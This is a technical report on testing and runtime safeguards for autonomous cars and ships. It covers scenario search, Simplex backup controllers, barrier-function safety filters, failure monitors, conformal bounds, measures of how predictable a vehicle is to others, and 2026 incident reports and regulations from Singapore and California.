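Ships are also harder to test because, as Patil and colleagues point out, they have large inertia and respond slowly, which leaves little room for quick corrections. A poor command may cause trouble only minutes later, so the tester has to simulate the whole encounter to see it. The main limit is the time needed to check the simulator against real vessels, rather than computing power. A real vessel takes 20 minutes to produce one 20-minute encounter for comparison, whereas Cui and colleagues' simulator carried out 50 commands for 65,536 vessels in 0.028 seconds on one graphics processor.

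### When a search finds nothing

Critics of scenario search object that it can find failures but cannot show that there are none. A search varies only what the tester allows, so if no scenario includes fog, it will never find a policy's failures in fog. Low robustness may also fail to lead the optimiser towards a fault. Suppose a network fails in one millionth of the possible scenarios and behaves normally in all the neighbouring ones. Robustness then gives the optimiser no guidance, and 320 runs have about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding the fault. In Müller and colleagues' encounters, a scenario may contain up to 160 numbers, because the other ship can have two inputs at each of 80 steps.

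The objection is right that a search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none, and testers shouldn't use such a search to calculate a failure rate. But they can measure how good the search is. One way is to plant known faults, such as a steering delay or a policy from early in training, and count how many the search finds. A search that finds 19 of 20 planted faults deserves more trust than one that finds five, at least for faults like the planted ones.

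Testers can also estimate how many types of failure exist by running two different searches and comparing the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one search finds 20 types, the other finds 15, and 12 types appear in both lists. If all types were equally easy to find, there would be about 20 × 15/12 = 25 in total, of which the searches have found 23. If only three types appeared in both lists, the estimate would be 100, and the searches would have missed most of them. Both searches may miss types that are harder to find, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

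After developers fix the failures they found, they need new scenarios to estimate the remaining failure rate, because a policy trained on the old ones may have learned to handle those encounters without improving elsewhere. A developer who reports that a search found no failures should also state what the search could vary, how many runs it used and how many planted faults it caught.

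## Guarding the vehicle while it operates

Tests before release can miss rare failures, so developers also build safeguards that act while the vehicle is moving. In the Simplex architecture, a learned policy controls the vehicle until a runtime monitor detects danger and a switch transfers control to a simpler, verified backup controller. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes this design, which was already 20 years old at the time. The standard ASTM F3269 sets out a similar arrangement for aircraft functions that are too complex to certify by conventional means.

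*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for learned systems that engineers cannot fully verify. With Simplex, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can all be small.

### Switching while the backup can still succeed

A backup that takes over too late is useless. Call a state recoverable if the backup can keep the vehicle safe from there. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a similar test, which counts a state as safe only if at least one emergency manoeuvre within the limits of the actuators keeps the vehicle safe. The developer has to prove that:

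- the backup keeps the vehicle safe from every state classed as recoverable, whatever the allowed disturbances;
- the vehicle starts in a recoverable state;
- whenever the monitor leaves the policy in control, the vehicle will still be in a recoverable state when the backup could next take over, whatever the policy commands until then.

The last condition has to include delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop once braking begins, but the monitor runs only every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. If the car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during those 0.4 seconds, it covers 6.16 metres and then needs 24.96 metres to stop. The monitor must switch to the backup while the obstacle is at least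 31.1 metres away. If it waited until 22.5 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at 9.3 metres per second, about 33 km/h.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches to the backup controller. One requires engineers to verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. The other makes no assumptions about the backup and checks its plan during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach, so the backup can also be a neural network. The vehicle carries out a new command only if it has a safe sequence of backup commands to follow afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last sequence that passed the check. In the paper's simulations, this prevented collisions among F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.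 The check has to finish in time on the vehicle's computer, and it is only as accurate as its model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

A cautious proof may classify too few states as recoverable, so the backup takes over more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for a mobile robot by giving it several backups and recalculating where each one is safe while the robot operates.

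Developers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. In the traditional design, the backup never returns control (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*), so a taxi would end its trip after every false alarm. Phan and colleagues let the policy resume control and retrain it to avoid repeating the error, but retraining changes the policy after it has been tested. The condition for returning control to the policy should be stricter than the condition for letting it keep control, or control may switch back and forth every few moments.

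### Correcting a command with a barrier function

A safety filter can correct the policy's commands gradually instead of replacing the policy altogether. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It plays the same role as the barrier certificates used in offline proofs, with the sign reversed. At each step, the filter requires

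dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The vehicle may approach the limit quickly while h is large, but must slow its approach as h shrinks. At h = 0, it may not go any further.

In an example with invented numbers, a car at v = 15 metres per second is d = 40 metres from a stopped obstacle. It can brake at b = 5 metres per second squared and should stop at least 5 metres short. A suitable function is

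h = d − v²/(2b) − 5 = 40 − 22.5 − 5 = 12.5

The gap shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the rate a, the car's acceleration. Therefore

dh/dt = −v − va/b = −15 − 3a

With α = 0.5, the filter requires −15 − 3a ≥ −6.25, so a must be at most −2.92 metres per second squared. The filter replaces a policy command of −1 with −2.92, the nearest permitted value, and leaves a command of −4 unchanged.

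At the same speed, the limit depends on the gap as follows:

| Gap (m) | h (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Result when the policy commands −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32.5 | +0.42 | −1 |
| 50 | 22.5 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 40 | 12.5 | −2.92 | −2.92 |
| 30 | 2.5 | −4.58 | −4.58 |
| 25 | −2.5 | −5.42 | No permitted command |

A vehicle with several controls, such as thrust and steering, needs a small optimisation, usually a quadratic program. It searches the commands that satisfy the barrier condition and the actuator limits for the one with the smallest squared difference from the policy's command.

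*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists three premises behind the guarantee. The vehicle must be able to satisfy the barrier condition within its limits, the program must have a solution at every step, and h must not mark any failure state as safe. A slippery road can break the first premise. If the car in the example can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it hits the obstacle at 5 metres per second, even though the filter demands harder braking from the start. A developer therefore has to choose b for the worst permitted road and load, or give the car a reliable way to estimate b.

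### When no command is permitted

In the last row of the table, the filter requires more braking than the car can produce. This can happen if an obstacle appears suddenly or the perception network detects it late. Two requirements can also conflict. If the autonomous car must brake at 2.92 metres per second squared or more to avoid an obstacle ahead, but at no more than 2 because another car is close behind, no command satisfies both requirements.

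*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that can establish in advance that a filter will always have a solution within a region of states. The results apply to linear models, so they don't directly cover a ship whose drag rises with the square of its speed.

Ordinary optimisation software may also fail to find a solution that exists, and it does not distinguish this failure from a case with no solution, as Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) point out in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They give an exact test of whether a permitted command exists, and a method that finds the best one in a limited number of steps. Both are for a filter with one safety condition and a fixed range for each control, but vehicles surrounded by traffic usually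 need several conditions at once.

Many developers add a slack variable, which lets the filter break the barrier condition at a penalty, so that the vehicle always receives a command. The guarantee doesn't hold while the slack is positive. Positive slack doesn't prove that no safe command existed, because the penalty for a violation may have been smaller than the penalty for a large correction. Developers should therefore record every use of slack and specify what the vehicle does when no safe command exists.

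### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check for conditions in which the policy is likely to fail. Many monitors compare each input with the training data and raise an alarm when the input differs too much from that data, or is "out of distribution". Others learn from recorded failures.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

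Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors on VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They counted a plan as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds, or led to a collision that the human had avoided. VAD failed in 31 per cent of 5,119 recorded moments. Monitors that measured how unfamiliar the camera images or the network's overhead view looked had AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526, little or no better than chance. A monitor trained on failures scored 0.900 using only the car's motion, the driving instruction and the planned path.

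Even if the better monitor rejected the riskiest fifth of the plans, 17 per cent of the remaining plans would still be failures. Its AUROC fell to 0.703 for predicting which plans would pass within a metre of another road user. Passing that close matters more for safety than disagreeing with a human driver. The tests were also open-loop. Unfamiliarity was more informative for a second network, which draws lane maps. The best monitor based on unfamiliarity scored 0.729 there. A developer therefore has to show that a monitor works for the particular network it guards.

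Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor a network that predicts the paths of other vehicles. Their method compares recent prediction errors with the usual pattern and adds up the differences until they cross a threshold. It produced the following results:

| Traffic | AUROC | False-alarm rate when detecting 95% of unfamiliar scenes |
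|---|---|---|
| American highways | 0.93 | 24% |
| City streets in Boston and Singapore | 0.89 | 31% |
| Dense streets in Beijing | 0.84 | 39% |

The strongest earlier method had false-alarm rates of 36, 43 and 51 per cent, so this is a clear improvement, but false alarms are still far too frequent for a monitor that stops the car. If 1 in 1,000 highway scenes were unfamiliar, for example, the monitor would correctly flag 95 scenes in every 100,000 and raise about 24,000 false alarms, roughly 250 for each correct one. Guo and Su also created the unfamiliar test scenes artificially, by shifting recorded paths by about half a metre on average, so detection rates may differ in real snow or around an emergency vehicle.

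The method also responds late, because the error of a three-second prediction is only known three seconds later. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 45 metres in that time, more than the gap in the braking example. Such a monitor is better suited to slowing the car in difficult traffic than to triggering an emergency stop.

The most dangerous perception failure is often missing a person. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to reject images in which an object detector had missed someone. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent in all images. In the accepted images of rain, snow and fog, it found only 71.4 per cent. The images were general photographs rather than driving data, but the results show that a monitor can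 itself become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

At sea, there is often more time to act on a warning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts an autonomous vessel's next state and checks whether that state would be unfamiliar, so the monitor can raise an alarm before the vessel reaches it.

### Conformal prediction

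A network can output an estimate of its own uncertainty, but that estimate can be wrong. Conformal prediction instead calculates an error bound from the network's measured errors on recorded data. Suppose a network predicts where another car will be in two seconds. A developer measures the prediction error in 99 recorded scenes that were not used for training. If the 90th smallest error is, say, 1.8 metres, the planner keeps the car at least 1.8 metres from each predicted position.

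A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks among the old ones, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it is at most 1.8 metres. In general, with N recorded errors and an accepted failure probability δ, the bound is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, in the sorted list. This works for any network and any pattern of errors.

The guarantee assumes that the new scene and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is false if the recordings come from dry roads and the car drives in snow. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) warns that the safety guarantee then no longer holds. The guarantee is also an average over all scenes. If four-fifths of the scenes are on straight roads and the rest are at junctions, a bound that holds in 98 per cent of the straight-road scenes and only 58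 per cent of the junction scenes still reaches 90 per cent overall.

Using the bound can also make it invalid. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins change how the vehicles behave, which may change the errors. If a car leaves more room, for example, other drivers may cut in more often.

A change in traffic can also make the bound too large. In *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), a bound with a target of 90 per cent held in 89.7 per cent of ordinary test cases. When the researchers calibrated it on slow traffic and applied it to fast traffic, it held in 99.8 per cent, because faster vehicles moved more predictably. A car using that bound would leave more room than it needed. Calibrating on fast traffic and driving in slow traffic would probably leave more errors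 outside the bound.

Robust versions enlarge the bound to cover any change up to a chosen size, but someone has to justify that size. Rahaman and colleagues also generate synthetic data for the current conditions from something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) links the bounds to the formal rules described earlier. The monitor calculates the lowest robustness of any path within the bounds and triggers a safety override if it is negative.

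Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, combine conformal prediction with a barrier filter. Their filter uses recorded accelerations of cars ahead to set the acceleration limit for the car behind. On average, it allowed an acceleration 5.90 metres per second squared higher than a filter that assumed the worst case. In simulation, 99.97 per cent of 10,000 trials met the safety criterion, above the 85 per cent the theory required.

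This guarantee can require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants the car to stay safe for ten steps with a probability of 95 per cent, and wants 85 per cent confidence that the recorded sample isn't misleading. Each step may fail with a probability of at most δ = 1 − 0.95^(1/10), about 0.5 per cent, and the allowance for a misleading sample is β = 0.15/10 per step. The developer then needs more than ln(1/β)/(2δ²) recorded accelerations, or about 80,000.

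Lee and colleagues assume that the front car's acceleration at each step is independent of the one before, but real drivers who start an emergency stop usually keep braking. If hard braking had a 1 per cent chance at each step, independence would make ten such steps in a row practically impossible, yet that is what happens in an emergency stop. They made the same assumption in their simulation, so the 99.97 per cent figure does not test it.

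### A barrier filter among ten ships

*Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) addresses miscalibrated uncertainty for an uncrewed surface vessel. The vessel tracks other ships with a Kalman filter, a standard method that estimates each ship's position and how uncertain that estimate is. If the sensors are noisier than the filter assumes, it underestimates the uncertainty. The researchers compare the estimated uncertainty with the actual pattern of errors to calculate a trust score between 0 and 1. Experience with a low trust score counts for less in value learning, where a network learns to predict how well each situation will turn out.

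They tested the policy among three to six ships. For three seconds in each run, the position data were two seconds old and had 100 times the usual error variance, while the Kalman filter assumed normal conditions. The policy reached its goal without a collision in 91.38 per cent of runs. Four other learned policies succeeded in 76.45 to 86.13 per cent, and a controller that optimised its route without learning succeeded in 33.63 per cent. The policy's lead over the best of the other learned policies was not statistically significant, because results varied greatly between training runs.

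Zhang and colleagues then added a barrier filter, which widens the danger zone around a ship when its position is uncertain and accounts for how quickly the vessel can brake or turn. With three to ten ships, the success rate was 83.63 per cent without a filter, 88.00 per cent with an existing barrier filter and 93.63 per cent with the new one. With ten ships, more than were used in the policy's training, the rate was 82.0 per cent with the new filter and 68.5 per cent with the existing one. In one ten-ship encounter, the existing filter had no permitted correction left after 2.7 seconds, and the vessel collided 1.2 seconds later. In the same encounter, the new filter intervened almost immediately and prevented the collision.

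The other 18 per cent of runs, 36 of 200, failed. Most of these failures were probably collisions, because collisions made up nearly all the failures with three to six ships. The proof behind the filter covers only one other ship and assumes that a permitted command always exists. With several ships, the filter can use slack, and the proof then no longer applies. With ten ships, the vessel also followed the COLREGs in only 53.04 per cent of the relevant encounters.

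These results support the claim that the new filter is better than the old one, but they do not show that the vessel is safe. Even 200 successes in 200 runs would only have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate was below 1.5 per cent. The 18 per cent also does not predict how often a ship would fail in service, because the simulation put 2-metre boats in a square 32 metres wide, far more crowded than most waters, and the other boats kept to straight lines without trying to avoid a collision.

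### Why a ship can't simply stop

A car's usual fallback is to slow down and stop, preferably at the roadside, but stopping in a lane can block an ambulance or cause a crash. A fallback that depends on remote staff can also fail when many cars need help at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco.

Stopping is often the wrong response for a ship under way. The IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow an emergency stop to take up to 15 ship lengths, or 4.5 kilometres for a 300-metre ship. The ship also loses steering as it slows, because a rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it. Once stopped, the ship drifts, and a one-knot current would carry it almost 2 kilometres in an hour, perhaps into shallow water or another ship's path.

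Stopping can also break the collision rules, because a stand-on vessel normally has to keep its speed. A ship that stops its engines without anchoring still counts as under way, so it generally keeps its duties towards other ships.

The fallback therefore has to depend on the situation. A ship might hold its course while another gives way, slow to the lowest speed at which it can still steer, head for open water, or anchor where the depth allows. Some vessels can hold position with thrusters. The verifier has to show that one of these options is available throughout the voyage and keeps the ship safe until a person can take over.

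### One perception fault can defeat every safeguard

If the policy, the monitor and the backup all use the same perception system, one error can give all three the wrong data. Suppose the obstacle in the barrier example is 40 metres away, but perception places it at 60. The filter then allows the car to accelerate at up to 0.42 metres per second squared when it should brake at 2.92, even though every component behaves as its designers proved it would for the data it receives.

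*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate computers don't solve this problem, because their learned components can share the same faults. It applies the Simplex idea to perception, where different algorithms or sensors can check one another. For example, a simple radar check might detect an obstacle that the camera's neural network misses.

Different sensors can fail together. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 in 1,000 obstacles. If their failures are independent, both miss 1 in a million. If the radar instead misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera misses, perhaps because heavy spray affects both, the rate is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Developers therefore have to measure how often the sensors fail together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

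### Needless interventions

A false alarm can cause an accident. Suppose a monitor mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second. A driver travelling at the same speed 12 metres behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, but still hits the autonomous car with a speed difference of 5 metres per second (18 km/h). At sea, a needless turn can confuse another ship's crew that has already begun to give way.

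Filters can also "chatter", making rapid corrections back and forth, which Jäger and colleagues list as a drawback. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and other road users or crews could struggle to predict the vehicle's next move.

A less sensitive monitor intervenes less often but misses more real dangers. Developers can reduce this trade-off by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak warning might make a car leave a larger gap or a ship slow down early, while an emergency manoeuvre would require a stronger warning or confirmation from a second sensor. Waiting for confirmation takes time, so the developer must include that delay in the switching calculation, and the monitor must start acting further from the obstacle.

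## Checking that drivers, crews and emergency workers can predict the vehicle

A vehicle can obey every traffic rule and still cause a collision by doing something that the people around it did not expect. Take two cars travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), 14 metres apart. The car in front is autonomous and brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. The driver behind can brake just as hard, but only after a response time. If there is a queue ahead, the driver expects the braking, responds within 0.75 seconds and stops with 3.5 metres to spare. If the light is green and the road is clear, the driver takes 1.5 seconds and hits the autonomous car at a closing speed of 9 metres per second. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

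The police would probably blame the driver behind for following too closely, but the collision would not have happened if the front car had done what that driver expected. An assessor therefore has to check predictability separately from compliance with the rules.

### Four measures of predictability

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, rates a hazard partly by how easily the driver can control it. A driverless car has no such driver. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose to add a rating for how well other road users can anticipate the car before they have to commit to a response of their own. They suggest four measures:

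- Conformity compares the car's path with a model of the motion that people expect in that situation. The score is the share of paths drawn from the model that are at least as unlikely as the car's own path, so a low score means unusual behaviour.
- Intent clarity measures how certain an observer could be about what the car will do next.
- Signal consistency covers how long the indicator flashes before the car moves sideways, and how often signals and motion contradict each other.
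- Kinematic surprise counts abrupt movements that have no explanation in the traffic.

Intent clarity is 1 − H/log n, where n is the number of possible intentions and H is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a cyclist thinks a car is equally likely to give way or go, the clarity is 0. If the cyclist is 90 per cent sure it will give way, the clarity is 0.53.

The most useful part of the proposal is a time limit. The car's intention must become clear before the other person has to decide, with enough time left to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cyclist must commit in 3 seconds and needs 1 second to respond. The cyclist must be able to tell within 2 seconds that the car will stop. A car that brakes late and firmly might make this clear only after 2.4 seconds and fail, even though it stops at the line. A car that starts slowing earlier might make it clear after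 1.6 seconds and pass.

Each measure gets a class from P0 (within its limits) to P3 (systematic failure), and the worst class becomes the car's overall rating. If the rating is poor, the hazard counts as harder to control. Shinde and colleagues present this as additional evidence and leave the standard's own ratings unchanged. They say no threshold suits every situation, so developers would have to calibrate each limit for the type of traffic and observer before relying on a P0 rating.

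The fourth measure is weak because it excuses hard braking if there was a good reason, such as a pedestrian hidden from view. That is a fair way to judge the car, but the driver behind may not have seen the pedestrian either, and would be as surprised as if the car had braked for no reason. A developer should record justified and unjustified braking separately and count both when estimating the risk of a collision from behind.

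### Surprise relative to a prediction model

A developer can estimate how surprising a vehicle's behaviour is by comparing it with a prediction network's predictions. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) used a Waymo network trained on real traffic to give probabilities for where each road user will be in the next few seconds.

The usual measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of what happened. One drawback is that even the most likely outcome has a positive score. If ten outcomes are equally likely, for example, each scores 2.3, although none of them would surprise anyone. The Waymo researchers therefore use

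residual information = log(P_max/P_observed)

where P_max is the probability of the most likely outcome. If the network gives a 90 per cent chance that a car will continue, 9 per cent that it will slow gently and 1 per cent that it will brake hard, these outcomes score 0, 2.3 and 4.5.

Their other measure, Antithesis, compares an earlier prediction with a newer one for the same moment and counts only outcomes that seemed unlikely at first but have become more likely. It can react sooner because hard braking changes a car's predicted position before it changes the actual position much.

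Dinparastdjadid and colleagues demonstrated the measures on two recorded events. In one, a human driver cut in suddenly, and in the other, a human driver stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis peaked in both, but the height of the peak depended on how far back the earlier prediction was made and how far ahead both predictions looked. Two events are too few to set a threshold.

A developer could turn such a score into a test by applying it to human drivers on the same streets and finding the level they exceed once in 1,000 kilometres. A new software version would fail if it exceeded that level more often. Because the result would depend on the habits in the training data, a car that keeps to the speed limit would look surprising where most people speed. The score can also underestimate the surprise of a driver whose view is blocked by a van, because the network may have information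 that the driver lacks.

Most recorded driving contains little interaction, so developers also need to find the scenes where surprise would matter. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, alter one vehicle's movements in a recorded scene and measure how far the predicted paths of the others shift. The best version of their measure correlated at more than 0.82 with a model trained on people's judgements of which scenes were more interactive. Fewer than a tenth of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, involved significant interaction. The method helps a tester choose scenes, but a high score only means that others would have to react if the vehicle did something different, not that the vehicle behaved badly.

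### Whether an attentive driver could respond in time

Another approach is to simulate the person who has to react. Waymo uses a model called NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. Its clock starts at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. Brake lights on a clear road start the clock, but brake lights in front of a red signal do not. The ramp-up time is the time from then until the danger is unmistakable. Waymo's researchers fitted a line to 36 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes:

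response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

People respond faster when a conflict develops faster. The relationship is loose, with a correlation of 0.55, but a single fixed response time would be too long for sudden conflicts and too short for gradual ones.

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, use NIEON as a pass criterion. They group scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user, so that a good average can't hide a weakness with, say, cyclists. In each group, Waymo's software must match or beat the model at avoiding collisions and serious injuries. The standard is demanding because the model never looks away, as every real driver sometimes does. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk for the responding driver. But the tests cover only situations in which the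 autonomous car has to respond to someone else's surprising behaviour, so they don't show whether other people can respond to the car.

To test how another driver would react to the autonomous vehicle, the tester has to use a model of driver behaviour to control the other vehicle. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes a related use of such a model. After a test driver takes over, Waymo simulates what its car would have done without the takeover. If the car would have slowed for a pedestrian and come into conflict with the vehicle behind, the recording can't show how that vehicle's driver would have reacted, so Waymo uses a behaviour model to simulate the driver braking or swerving.

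The next table applies the response formula to the two cars from the start of this section, which travel 14 metres apart at 14 metres per second. The ramp-up times are assumptions, and the last column adds one second in which the driver behind is looking away.

| Braking of the autonomous car (m/s²) | Ramp-up time (s) | Response time (s) | Braking needed behind, attentive driver (m/s²) | Braking needed behind, driver looks away (m/s²) |
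|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.57 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 5.4 | 23 |

If the car behind can brake at 8 metres per second squared, an attentive driver avoids a collision in all three cases, but a driver who looks away avoids one only when the autonomous car brakes gently. A test with only the attentive driver would therefore pass behaviour that leads to crashes in real traffic. That test is a reasonable minimum to run before tests with realistic gaps and lapses of attention.

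The model also doesn't suit every conflict. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) argues that when a vehicle comes straight at them, drivers first wait to see what it will do, so a simple response time is misleading. Testers also can't predict from response times which way a driver will swerve. In *Looking for an out* (2025), Johnson, Engström and colleagues used a driving simulator to study how people choose and carry out evasive manoeuvres. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) combines timing and choice of manoeuvre in one model, but its build-up of surprise contains no random variation, so a tester who wants to know how often people would fail to respond in time needs to add the differences between drivers.

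### Singapore's first quarterly report

Real traffic shows how people respond to an autonomous vehicle without any model. On 4 December 2026, Singapore's Land Transport Authority published the first of its quarterly reports. The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026) gives the main figures: 30 vehicles, about 189,300 kilometres from January to September, and no accidents with injuries or deaths. The report covers three incidents from that period and four from the weeks after it, which The Straits Times' *What happened in the 7 incidents involving self-driving vehicles since July 2026* (2026) describes one by one:

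| Date | What the autonomous vehicle did | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | Slowed smoothly to check for traffic | A car hit it from behind |
| 13 August | Braked as it approached a green light | Two vehicles behind had to brake |
| 25 September | Stopped to give way to an oncoming vehicle | A car hit it from behind |
| 31 October | Stopped in a yellow box | No reaction reported |
| 5 November | Turned left while pedestrians were at the crossing | A girl began to cross, and the vehicle and its safety operator both braked and steered away |
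| 5 November | Slowed during a U-turn | The oncoming vehicle slowed too |
| 6 November | Began a lane change, then aborted it | The vehicle behind had to slow twice |

In five of the seven incidents, another driver hit the autonomous vehicle or slowed down because of it. The authorities cleared the autonomous vehicles in both collisions. They treated the braking at a green light as a traffic violation, although CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA’s first report* lists that case as still under review.

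The finding on fault doesn't show whether the two vehicles were predictable. To judge that, an assessor would need to know how close the cars behind were, whether human drivers usually slow at the same places, and when others could first tell that each vehicle was going to stop. Two collisions in 189,300 kilometres is a rate of 10.6 per million kilometres, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.3 to 38. There is also no comparable figure for human drivers, because Singapore's official accident rate excludes collisions without injuries.

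The injury record is no more conclusive. The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 0.37 accidents per million kilometres for human-driven vehicles. At that rate, human drivers would have had an average of 0.07 accidents over the distance the autonomous vehicles covered, so a clean record was likely even if the autonomous vehicles were several times more dangerous. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse would take about 8.1 million kilometres without an accident, or more than 20 years at the third quarter's pace. Some of the vehicles also had safety operators on board who could intervene.

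The descriptions of individual incidents are more useful than the rates. They include cases without a collision, such as a U-turn in which the autonomous vehicle slowed because an oncoming vehicle had sped up slightly, and the oncoming vehicle then slowed as well. Once the vehicles have driven farther, an assessor could use the same reports to calculate a rate of forced braking and compare it with the rate behind human-driven shuttles on the same routes.

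### Emergency scenes

Firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews often direct traffic by hand, close roads without notice and need drivers to do things the law normally forbids. They must know whether an approaching vehicle will stop, follow a gesture or drive over a hose. On 8 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles, saying it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Its examples included vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

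A car that stops in its lane as a fallback can cause this kind of obstruction, so a developer can't assume the stop was safe just because nothing hit the car.

California already requires developers to answer an emergency telephone line within 30 seconds and to fit each driverless vehicle with a two-way voice device. They must also direct their vehicles out of an area within two minutes of an electronic message from the emergency services. Senate Bill 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, keeps these duties. From July 2028, it also requires:

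- local technicians who can move or tow a vehicle, whom the company must dispatch immediately when one blocks traffic or emergency access;
- immediate notice to local authorities of the location and condition of vehicles when a whole fleet fails;
- enough communications capacity for the largest number of vehicles that may need remote help at once;
- quarterly records of response times and obstructions, which the state will publish in summary for each company.

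Local governments may seek up to $10,000 per vehicle if a vehicle blocks an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes.

As The Legal 500 describes them, these rules mostly make it easier to remove a vehicle that is already in the way. Even with the two-minute limit, a car travelling at 10 metres per second can cover 1.2 kilometres in the time allowed, so cars close to a fire or crash have to recognise the scene on their own. A developer could test this on a closed road with cones, hoses, flashing lights and officers who have not been briefed on the vehicle. Before each run, the officers would say what they expect the vehicle to do. The developer would then record how often they were right, how often the vehicle obeyed their signals and how long they needed to get it moved.

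### Marking a vehicle as autonomous

People may find it easier to predict a car they recognise as autonomous. On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed that marker lamps on such vehicles be cyan and meet common requirements for position, brightness and visibility. The lamps would be optional for manufacturers. The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that NHTSA supports the proposal with an international survey in which more than 80 per cent of drivers wanted a lamp to identify automated vehicles. NHTSA also expects the lamps to help police and emergency crews.

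The survey recorded what drivers want but did not test whether they drive more safely near a marked vehicle. To test this, a researcher could send the same car along the same route with the lamp on and off and compare how closely people follow, how hard they brake and how often they cut in. In Singapore, LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol* announced purple shuttles labelled "Autonomous Shuttle", with an amber beacon on the roof. Both rear-end collisions happened in Punggol. If the vehicles carried these markings, the markings did not prevent those collisions, but two cases can't show how many others they prevented.

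Critics object that drivers may exploit a vehicle they know to be cautious. In an invented example, a driver who pushes in saves 6 seconds if the other car gives way, but loses 10 minutes to a scrape if it doesn't. Pushing in then saves time on average only if the other car gives way more than 99 per cent of the time. The driver therefore has no reason to risk it with a human who gives way 95 per cent of the time, but does with a car that always gives way. The lamp shows drivers which car that is.

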